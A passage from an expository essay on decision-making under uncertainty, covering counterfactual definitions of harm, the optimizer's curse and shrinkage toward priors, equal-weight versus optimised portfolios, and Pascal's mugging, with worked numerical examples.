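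Beckers and colleagues object that comparing with no treatment makes inaction look perfectly safe. By this measure, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, and would do better than one who gave Treatment 2, although 30 more patients in every hundred would die if nobody were treated. Richens and colleagues themselves prove that the default action has an expected harm of zero in any model. They answer that this is trivial, because no action can be worse than itself, and that they do not claim that the default is harmless in any deeper sense. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not help a decision-maker who ranks actions by expected harm alone, because no action can score lower than zero.

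The harm-averse objective has a milder form of the problem because it also counts benefits. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so it is better when λ is below 3. At λ = 100, the highest value in the aripiprazole example, the doctor would withhold any treatment that saved fewer than 101 patients for each one it killed.

The default action has the advantage, even when it is not inaction. Suppose the reservoir operator's default is to hold the level, and any season with a flood at a low level would also have one at a higher level. The probability of a result worse than the default is then 0 for holding, 0.05% for the barrier, 0.1% for the slight rise and 1.9% for filling. The harm rule now favours holding, whereas it favoured the barrier when H contained every flood. If the operator normally fills the reservoir, filling has a counterfactual harm of zero, and holding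 the level does "harm" in about 98% of seasons by giving up a gain of 40.

If harm means any bad outcome, inaction has no such advantage and can easily be the riskiest choice, as it is for the patients who go untreated. Anyone designing a guardrail that refuses by default therefore has to decide whether the consequences of refusing count as harm.

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default action for comparison. If a doctor ignores a guideline and gives no treatment, they say the default should be the treatment the guideline required. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the default is also to do nothing, so they find no harm, though they add that failing to help may still be wrong. Both defaults seem sensible, but choosing them requires a judgement about duty that the formula does not supply.

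Choosing a default utility involves a similar judgement. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that leaving him alone harms nobody. That conclusion seems to require a default in which the five patients die. If their default is being alive, as they are today, then not operating harms all five by the formula above.

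### Russian roulette

"First, do no harm" may be incoherent as well as dependent on a default. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) considers a rule that scores killing someone who would have lived as −1 and saving someone who would have died as only +0.5. Apart from the scale, this is the harm-averse objective with λ = 1. Suppose there are two games of Russian roulette, one that kills the player with probability 1/6 and one that does so with probability 1/7.

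1. Compared with not playing, the first game scores −1/6 and the second −1/7. The rule correctly ranks the second game as less bad.
2. Now suppose the player must play, the 1/6 game is the status quo, and the question is whether to switch to the 1/7 game. The results of the two games are independent.
3. The player would survive both games with probability 30/42 and die in both with probability 1/42. Switching saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.
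4. The switch scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule recommends staying with the more dangerous game.

Even slight harm aversion produces this result. Any λ above 0.2 is enough, because the switch saves only six players for every five it kills. A player who started with the 1/7 game would also refuse to switch, so the rule favours the status quo in both cases.

A defender of the rule could deny that the two results are independent, but this reply is fairly weak because independence is the natural assumption for two separate spins of a cylinder. If everyone who would survive the 1/6 game would also survive the 1/7 game, switching to the 1/7 game would kill nobody and save one player in 42, so the rule would recommend it.

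Gelman and Mikhaeil themselves drop a different premise, that each player's outcome in each game is already settled. They calculate the player's chance of survival, which is 5/6 in one game and 6/7 in the other, before applying the unequal weights. Switching then scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. They keep the original calculation for cases such as a snakebite with two antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition, because switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved.

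Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, find that this repair can be carried out in more than one way. They also show that, under mild conditions, some ordinary utility function gives the same recommendations as the repair, so the special weight on harm disappears. They prefer to reject the premise that utility may depend only on what actually happens. If an outcome includes what would have happened under each alternative, a death that the switch caused is a different outcome from one that would have happened anyway. Preferences over these fuller outcomes can satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

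They support this with the same numbers in another setting. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. About 83% of those released would not be rearrested before trial, compared with 86% under bail. If an arrestee's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who cares especially about harm from state coercion could reasonably choose release.

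I would also reject this premise, but a rule can be coherent without being sensible. The roulette player who follows this one still ends up with the more dangerous game. The judge has a reason to treat harm caused by the state differently from other harm, but the player has no such reason because he simply wants to live.

Changing the default from one comparison to the next causes a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical case with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis:

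- With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the others keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant disease, an outcome second only to death.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent infection.

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who adopts each new treatment unless it harms more patients than it helps could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Comparing every option with the same default removes the cycle, because each option then has a single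 figure for harm, but it also brings back the default's advantage.

### The causal model as a further source of error

An operator can count the floods that happened, but not those that a different water level would have prevented. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) divides patients into those who would do well with or without treatment, those who would do badly with or without it, those whom it helps and those whom it harms. Each patient either receives the treatment or does not, so no one can tell from the results alone which group a patient belongs to. Even a perfect trial shows only how many patients do well with the treatment and how many do well without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) therefore derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people harmed, instead of a single estimate.

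The bounds can be wide. For both treatments in the example, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from zero to 20%, which is the share of treated patients who die. Even with exact survival rates from a trial with unlimited patients, the doctor could not tell that one treatment harms nobody and the other harms 10%. Those figures come from the causal model, in which the three traits are independent.

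Adding non-experimental data to trial data can sometimes narrow the bounds on the probability of harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) examines a case in which the trial alone gives a lower bound of 0, and adding non-experimental data raises it to 0.21. The exact probability in that case is also 0.21, but only because of hidden regularities that a decision-maker could not generally count on.

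*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that the expected value of a loss can be determined from data only if the loss is additive, meaning that it has a separate term for each possible outcome. A penalty for "died but would have lived" depends on two outcomes jointly, so its expected value cannot be determined from data. Defining harm by what caused the outcome, as Beckers and colleagues do, does not help, because *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that causal and counterfactual definitions both presuppose a causal model.

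Richens and colleagues argue that agents need such a model anyway. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances. In the main step of the proof, they construct two causal models that have identical outcome probabilities but in which the same action does different amounts of harm. The objective ranks the actions identically in both models, so it must be wrong in one of them. But this also means that a harm-averse agent cannot learn from outcome data which of the two models is true. The agent must estimate an extra quantity, and more data of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

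When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in place of the harm, so that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. The bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, against 0.5 for no treatment. If λ exceeds 1.5, the doctor withholds both, including Treatment 1, which harms nobody. A doctor who counted every death as harm would need only the survival rates. That doctor would treat, but would have no reason to prefer Treatment 1.

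## How estimation error misleads a maximiser of expected value

An operator who maximises expected value can misjudge a flood probability quite badly and still choose the right water level. The error matters only if it changes the choice, and a small error does that only when two options are nearly equal in value, so the wrong one is not much worse. Error is more likely to mislead an operator who chooses among several options with noisy estimates, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

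### The cost of a misjudged probability

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, study people who act on a rough probability as if it were exact. In one example, someone planning a wedding has to choose between an outdoor and an indoor venue months ahead. With illustrative utilities:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor venue | 100 | 20 |
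| Indoor venue | 70 | 80 |

1. If the probability of rain is *p*, the outdoor venue has an expected utility of 100 − 80*p* and the indoor venue 70 + 10*p*.
2. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, the critical probability. In general, *p*/(1 − *p*) at this point equals the outdoor venue's advantage in dry weather divided by the indoor venue's advantage in rain, here 30/60.
3. If the planner's estimate is on the same side of 1/3 as the true probability, the planner makes the right choice and the error costs nothing.
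4. If they are on opposite sides, the planner loses 90 times the distance between the true probability and 1/3.

A planner who puts the chance of rain at 40% when it is really 30% books the indoor venue and loses 3.

Over many such decisions, the average loss in expected value grows with the square of the error. Suppose the estimate is always too high by *e*, and the true probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The error changes the choice only if the true probability is less than *e* below 1/3, which happens with probability *e*. In those cases the distance to 1/3 averages *e*/2, so the average loss over all decisions is 90 × *e* × *e*/2, or 45*e*². An error of 10 percentage points loses 0.45 on average, and an error of 20 points loses 1.8.

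The same result holds when the decision is how much to do, such as how much to bet. An error in the probability shifts the chosen amount roughly in proportion. The curve of expected gain is almost flat near its peak, so a small shift reduces the gain roughly in proportion to the square of the shift. Aldous and Bruss illustrate this with the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximise the long-run growth of a bettor's money. For an even-odds bet on an event with a true probability of 55%, the growth rate is about 2 × (0.05² − ξ²) per bet, where ξ is the error in the bettor's estimate. A bettor who knows the true probability gains 0.5% per bet. One who estimates 57% gains 0.42%, and one who estimates 59% gains 0.18%, so doubling the error quadruples the loss in growth. At an estimate of 60% the growth rate is zero, and a bettor with a higher estimate loses money in the long run.

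Filling the reservoir has an expected value of 40 − 1,000*p*, where *p* is the probability of a flood if the operator fills it, and the slight rise has an expected value of 8. Filling is therefore better as long as *p* is below 3.2%. The operator estimates *p* at 2%, so the true probability could be up to 60% higher and filling would still be the right choice. If the true probability is 5%, filling has an expected value of −10, which is 18 less than that of the slight rise.

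This calculation assumes that the operator misjudged only the option of filling. If a faulty rainfall model understates every flood probability by the same factor, the slight rise is also worse than it looks. Filling then remains better than the slight rise until its flood probability reaches about 3.3%, and at 5% the mistake lowers expected value by 15 instead of 18.

Aldous and Bruss assume that the true probability is not close to 0 or 1, and exclude unlikely events with large consequences. Every flood probability in the reservoir table is close to 0. The critical probabilities are still correct, but an error of one percentage point changes the value of filling by 10 and the value of the barrier by 1,000, so the operator cannot assume that small errors do little harm. Aldous and Bruss also exclude systems that behave very differently on either side of a threshold. A small error in the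 estimated rate of infection can leave a government unsure whether a lockdown will work at all when an epidemic is near the point where it switches from dying out to spreading.

### Errors in the values

Underestimating the cost of a flood by some factor distorts its expected value as much as underestimating its probability by that factor. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, argues that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on probabilities and neglected values. He considers two acts and two possible states of the world, such as blocking or allowing a card payment that may be fraudulent. Let δ be the true difference in expected loss between the acts, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error in its estimate. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, then:

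expected extra loss = |δ| × Φ(−|δ|/σ)

Here Φ(−*t*) is the probability that a normal variable falls more than *t* standard deviations below its mean. The first factor is the expected value lost by choosing the wrong act, and the second is the probability of choosing it. As the difference between the acts grows, a wrong choice loses more but becomes less likely. The product is greatest when the acts differ by about 0.75σ, and even then it is only about 0.17σ.

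Bontempi then gives the probability and the costs the same standard error and compares the effects. Errors in the costs often raise the expected loss more, in some cases to three times the minimum. However, his formula for σ treats two terms that contain the same probability estimate as independent. With his costs of 0.3 and 0.5, the variance of the probability estimate should be multiplied by (0.3 + 0.5)² = 0.64, but the formula multiplies it by 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, which understates the effect of errors in the probability. In simulations without the independence assumption, errors in the costs were still worse on average. But giving a cost and a probability the same standard error is somewhat arbitrary, because costs can be in any unit.

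### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler use the term "optimizer's curse" for the bias that comes from choosing the highest of several estimates, even when each estimate is unbiased. They define an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would calculate. A company might pay $50,000 for a study that estimates this value, when finding it exactly would cost millions. The estimate is unbiased if, for any given true value, it equals that value on average.

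Suppose three options all have a true value of exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be above or below 0, so all three are below 0 one time in eight, and the highest is too high the other seven times. A decision-maker who expects to receive the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

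The result does not depend on the errors being normal, or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. Let *c* be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option.
2. The estimate for *c* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, and the true value of *c* is at most the true value of *b*.
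3. The estimate for *c* therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the estimate for *b* exceeds its own.
4. The true values alone determine which option is *b*. Its estimate is unbiased, so it exceeds the true value by 0 on average.
5. The estimate for *c* therefore exceeds its true value by 0 or more on average.

The average is strictly above 0 whenever the errors can put a worse option first.

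The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors. An error in the simulation made the disappointment in their original paper too small, as Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in a published correction:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
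|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 2, the disappointment is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The uncorrected figures, which still appear in Ben-Haim's notes and elsewhere, make the problem seem almost gone at that point.

The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share an error. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker then chooses an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same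 estimate of how much oil is there. The reservoir options similarly rely on one rainfall forecast, which may be wrong, but choosing between the options doesn't add a bias to it.

An operator who chooses the option with the lowest estimated flood probability has the same problem in reverse, because that estimate will tend to be too low.

### Disappointment and wrong choices

A disappointed decision-maker has not necessarily chosen badly. In the example with three options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.85, yet no other choice would have been better. Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), a post on his statistics blog, where he writes that the curse is that the resulting estimate of value is too optimistic, not that the optimiser makes bad decisions.

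Suppose the operator had no prior reason to think any option better than another, and every estimate had the same error variance. The highest estimate would need the largest reduction, but its option would still be the best choice after correction. The operator should still choose that option, but expect less value from it than first estimated.

An inflated forecast can still lead to bad decisions elsewhere, for example if the operator spends the expected gain in advance. Gelman describes a problem of this kind that he studied with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper. A decision-maker will choose between two options in whichever of several situations arises, and wants to know in advance what the whole arrangement is worth. Averaging the higher estimate from each situation gives an answer that is too high. A reservoir owner might make this mistake when deciding whether to buy an adjustable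 gate that offers a choice of two water levels each season. If the two levels are always equally good, the choice is worth nothing, but this method values it at 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error per season, so the owner may buy a useless gate.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the optimiser's curse can also lead a maximiser to choose a worse option. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50 and contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter produced each of these labels by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number of coins. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the first box contains.

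### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the option's true value before the analysis. If both the prior and the error are normal, the corrected estimate is:

*m* + *w* × (*V* − *m*), with *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here *V* is the original estimate, *m* is the mean of the prior, τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, so the correction moves the estimate towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A noisier estimate has a smaller weight and moves further.

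Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5.

| | Original estimate | Error | Weight | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.2 |

Option A looks twice as good as B before the correction and half as good after it. If both estimates had the same error and the same prior, the correction would give them the same weight and could not change their order.

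The correction removes the average disappointment because the corrected estimate is the average of all the true values that could have produced the known estimates. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the estimates that a given true value might produce, but a decision-maker knows the estimates and not the true values. Once the estimates are known, the choice of option is fixed, so the chosen option's true value equals its corrected estimate on average.

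Aldous and Bruss describe the same difference using a scatter plot of estimated and true probabilities. One regression line predicts the estimate from the truth, and the other predicts the truth from the estimate. Estimates are unbiased if the first line is the diagonal, and calibrated if the second one is. The two lines are close together when errors are small, which may be why people seldom distinguish unbiased estimates from calibrated ones.

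Knowing the size of one's own error can also change the best action. Aldous and Bruss consider a bookmaker who quotes one price to gamblers who think an event more likely than the bookmaker does, and another to those who think it less likely. If the gamblers' probabilities are spread evenly up to a distance L on either side of the true probability, a bookmaker who knows that probability should set each price L/3 away from it. A bookmaker whose estimate has a standard error of L/4 should widen that margin to about 0.45L. For the Kelly bettor, however, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve on taking the estimate at face value.

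If the prior and the error variances are right, the chosen option's value does not, on average, fall short of its corrected estimate. This answers another reader of Muehlhauser's post, who objected that the corrected figures are just new estimates with the same problem. But if the prior is too wide or the stated errors are too small, part of the optimiser's curse remains. The formula also assumes normal errors. If errors have heavy tails, a very high estimate may be almost entirely error.

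### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, develops this into a general objection. A "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people usually don't have. For the Bayesian remedy, that is a well-founded prior. The essay accepts that the remedy may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of records of both its estimates and the results, but most charitable programmes have no such records. GiveWell's recommendations on treating parasitic worms, for instance, depended on follow-ups to a single study.

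People without data often choose a prior by intuition, which can be unstable. The essay's estimate of the chance of whole-brain emulation within the writer's lifetime, for example, goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then to a compromise of 1 in 1,000. Treating every possibility as equally likely is no better in general, since not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal. The essay recommends using several different models, testing them where results are observable, and being sceptical of any model outside the range where it has worked.

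The reservoir example shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose the estimated flood probability has a standard error of 1 percentage point for filling the reservoir and 0.1 points for the slight rise. Since a flood costs 1,000, the standard errors of the expected values are 10 and 1.

| Prior for the value of a water level | Filling (estimate 20, error 10) | Slight rise (estimate 8, error 1) |
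|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The slight rise is better under the first prior, filling is better under the second, and the options are nearly tied under the third. The correction therefore gives no firm answer to an operator who has no firm basis for choosing between these priors.

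The essay is right that people can act without first turning all their uncertainty into credences, or degrees of belief. It quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that they must eventually do so. But a maximiser who uses the original estimates still relies on a prior. As the prior's standard deviation grows without limit, the weight *w* approaches 1 and the correction disappears. Taking estimates at face value is therefore equivalent to believing that a water level is as likely to be worth a million as to be worth ten, and a rough prior is usually a better guess than that.

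The decision may also need less precision than the objection implies. With a prior mean of 0, filling is better than the slight rise only if the prior's standard deviation is above about 8. The operator only has to judge whether it is above that value, and records from other reservoirs might be enough for that.

Another reply is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. This is the idea behind hierarchical models, which Gelman uses, as do Smith and Winkler. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. In the coin example, the labels on the nine noisy boxes have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the weight is 5/71.5, or 7%. The estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4,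 and the first box, with 50 coins, correctly ranks first. But nine labels give only a rough idea of the variance, and if it had been above about 76, the box marked 60 would have ranked first.

This method requires many comparable options and a known error variance. The commenter knew the dice, but the operator has no equivalent knowledge of the rainfall model. Repeated forecasts help to some extent, because a forecaster who finds that floods follow only 15% of their 20% forecasts can say 15% in future. For one-off events, Aldous and Bruss turn to prediction tournaments, in which a forecaster who gives an event probability *q* scores (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it does not, and the lowest total wins. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the same for every contestant, so differences in their scores show who has the smaller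 squared error, even though nobody learns *p*. This takes many questions. In a tournament of 100, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points beats one with a typical error of 20 about 75% of the time. Measuring the size of either error, rather than which is larger, requires assumptions that are hard to check.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its error before the value falls below that minimum. If the operator wants at least 0, filling has a margin of 20/10 = 2 and the slight rise 8/1 = 8, so the slight rise is more robust. If the minimum is above about 6.7, filling is more robust. The margin is the same ratio as in Roy's safety-first rule, with estimation error in place of the variation in returns. The method still requires knowing the size of the errors,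 and its answer depends on the minimum much as the Bayesian answer depends on the prior.

### Optimised portfolios and equal weights

Investment is a large practical test of how much estimation error harms a maximiser. Investors who use Markowitz's method choose the share of wealth to put in each asset by weighing the portfolio's expected return against its variance. With 25 assets, for example, they have to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances from past returns.

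DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models with the simple rule of putting an equal share in every asset. Several of the models were designed to reduce estimation error, some by Bayesian methods. The researchers used seven sets of monthly returns and tested each portfolio on months that had not contributed to its estimates. They measured the Sharpe ratio, the amount of trading, and the certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures.

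They also calculated how much data the basic Markowitz method would need to beat equal shares. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 250 years of monthly data for 25 assets and 500 years for 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years. Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), attributes the problem mainly to the estimates of average returns, which are harder to get right than covariances. The model with the best Sharpe ratios did not use average returns. It minimised variance and prohibited short sales, which are bets that an asset's price will fall.

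The draft gives an example of how the method magnifies small errors. Two assets each have a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money in the first asset, paid for by a short position of 535% in the second. The investor expects this portfolio to earn about 14.4% a year. It will actually earn 8% on average, the same as equal shares, with a standard deviation of about 26% instead of 20%.

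This is consistent with Aldous and Bruss's result. The loss still grows with the square of the error, but the multiplier can be very large. For two assets this closely correlated, misjudging both returns by a point in opposite directions causes about 200 times the loss of misjudging both by a point in the same direction. An investor with more assets also makes more errors. If the covariances are known and only the average returns are estimated, the expected loss is proportional to the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. This fits the calculation that 50 assets need twice as many months as 25.

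Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Their results include the Markowitz method's monthly Sharpe ratio when it is judged on the data used to choose the portfolio, and when it has to choose in advance from the previous ten years:

| Dataset | Markowitz, same data | Markowitz, chosen in advance | Equal shares |
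|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 21 US stock portfolios | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 24 US stock portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The method did worse in every dataset when it had to choose in advance, as we would expect from the optimizer's curse. Trading costs and changes in the markets may also explain some of the drop. Equal shares had the higher ratio in four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only for US industries. In the last dataset, the Markowitz method was significantly better. Gelmini and Uberti found more cases than the original study did in which some model beat equal shares, but no model did so on every dataset and criterion.

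Critics have questioned whether the original test was fair to optimisation. Collins reviews the debate in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, but cautions that he had not read most of the later papers in detail. Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in 2010 that the test was flawed because it used short runs of past returns as forecasts. In February 2009, for example, the average return on US shares over the previous five years was −5.66%, compared with about 3% for bonds. No investor who expected that to continue would have held shares. They found that optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones when the forecasts were based on longer records, or even when they were invented but plausible.

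This criticism supports the case for priors, since a plausible forecast is an estimate corrected with outside knowledge. Equal shares can be seen as an extreme correction, in which the investor ignores every estimated difference between the assets. The criticism also weakens the claim that optimisation needs centuries of data, because that figure applies to investors who know only past returns.

Later papers disagree about how often optimisation beats equal shares. By Collins's account, Allen and colleagues found in 2019 that optimisation was better for investors with modest forecasting ability. Hsu and colleagues had argued in 2018 that most of its reported successes came from data snooping, where researchers try many methods on the same historical data and publish those that happened to work. The optimizer's curse then affects researchers choosing among methods, as it does investors choosing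 among assets. Collins doubts that historical data can settle the question. He also points out that equal shares depend on what counts as an asset. Someone with two bonds and three stocks would put 40% in bonds by counting securities and 50% by counting types of asset.

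## Very small probabilities of very large stakes

A probability estimate of one in a billion is hard to check, because the event will almost certainly not happen even if the true probability is a thousand times higher. An investor who misjudges an average return, by contrast, will eventually see the mistake in the results.

Expected value is calculated by multiplying an outcome's probability by its value, so relative errors in the two estimates also multiply. Suppose engineers know the loss from a dam failure to within a factor of 2 and the probability of failure to within a factor of 1,000. The expected loss could then be wrong by a factor of 2,000, and knowing the loss exactly would only reduce this to 1,000. Almost all the error comes from the less certain estimate, which is usually the probability.

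Very small probabilities can be underestimated by much larger factors than ordinary ones. An estimate of 40% can be too low by a factor of at most 2.5, since no probability exceeds 100%, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by a factor of up to a billion. If the stakes are large enough, this one estimate can outweigh everything else in the decision.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward tomorrow. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger would keep a promise to repay ten times the wallet's contents at 1 in 1,000. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 2,000 times the contents, because the man probably doesn't have that much money.

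The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and giving up the wallet is equivalent to losing one, so Pascal hands it over.

The argument for paying has at least five premises, and there is a different reply for each:

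| Premise | Reply | What the reply concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Larger promises are not proportionally less credible | They are, so the expected value stays small | True probabilities |
| Refusing offers no similar chance of a similar reward | It does, and the chances cancel | True probabilities |
| Pascal's estimate is the right probability to use | He should allow for his own errors | Estimates only |
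| Every outcome counts in proportion to its probability | He should ignore the least likely ones | Mostly true probabilities |
| Utility grows without limit | It has an upper bound | Values, even with true probabilities |

A mugger's honesty has no long-run frequency, so its "true" probability here is the one that Pascal's evidence supports.

Pascal uses the first reply while the offer is in money. The mugger avoids it by asking for a single probability that covers every promise. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) defends the second reply on the grounds that refusing might also lead to many other unlikely, unmentioned rewards. This works only if the chances are balanced. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that infinite rewards cancel exactly in every case. If the chances differ by even 10⁻¹⁷, a reward of 10¹⁸ days still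 makes an expected difference of ten days.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal expects to meet more muggers tomorrow and decides today how to respond. If he could judge each mugger's honesty perfectly, the best plan would be to accept every offer that looked favourable at the time. But he might estimate the probability that a mugger is honest at 10⁻¹⁶ when it is 10⁻¹⁹. An offer of 10¹⁸ days would then be worth a tenth of a day in expectation, and he should refuse it.

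In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest (High) and half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability (Low). Pascal cannot tell the two types apart and guesses High or Low at random. The mugger asks Pascal for his estimate *p* and offers him 1.5/*p* days, so every offer seems to Pascal to have an expected value of 1.5 days.

1. Pascal's guess carries no information, so after either guess the average true probability is (10⁻¹⁶ + 10⁻²⁰)/2, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.
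2. If he guesses High, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. By the average in step 1, the offer is worth about 0.75 days. The wallet is worth 1, so he should plan to refuse.
3. If he guesses Low, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. That is worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

In general, let *q* be the average true probability among the cases in which Pascal's estimate is *p*. An offer of *k*/*p* days seems to be worth *k* days but is worth *kq*/*p* on average, so Pascal should refuse it whenever *kq*/*p* is less than 1. For a High guess, *q*/*p* is about one half, so he should refuse any offer that seems to be worth less than about 2 days. He should still accept the original offer, which seemed to be worth 100.

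Pascal objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless should ignore them and keep to a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger would then base the offer on that figure, and Pascal should always accept. Russell answers that real estimates carry some information, so Pascal ought to adjust his probability somewhat, but he can be wrong about how much, which is also the difficulty in choosing the weight in shrinkage.

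Russell's second model measures errors in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Before meeting a mugger, Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. His estimates have an error of three orders of magnitude. Russell concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he would refuse a hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one.

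That figure does not follow from the stated assumptions. The calculation should go as follows:

1. The weight on the estimate is 2²/(2² + 3²), or about 0.31. An estimate of 10⁻¹² therefore moves the middle of Pascal's distribution from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸.
2. The true probability remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude.
3. Expected value depends on the average probability. With this much uncertainty, the average is about 1,500 times the middle value, because the few cases in which the probability is far higher contribute most of it.
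4. The average is therefore about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², and Pascal should raise his estimate instead of lowering it.

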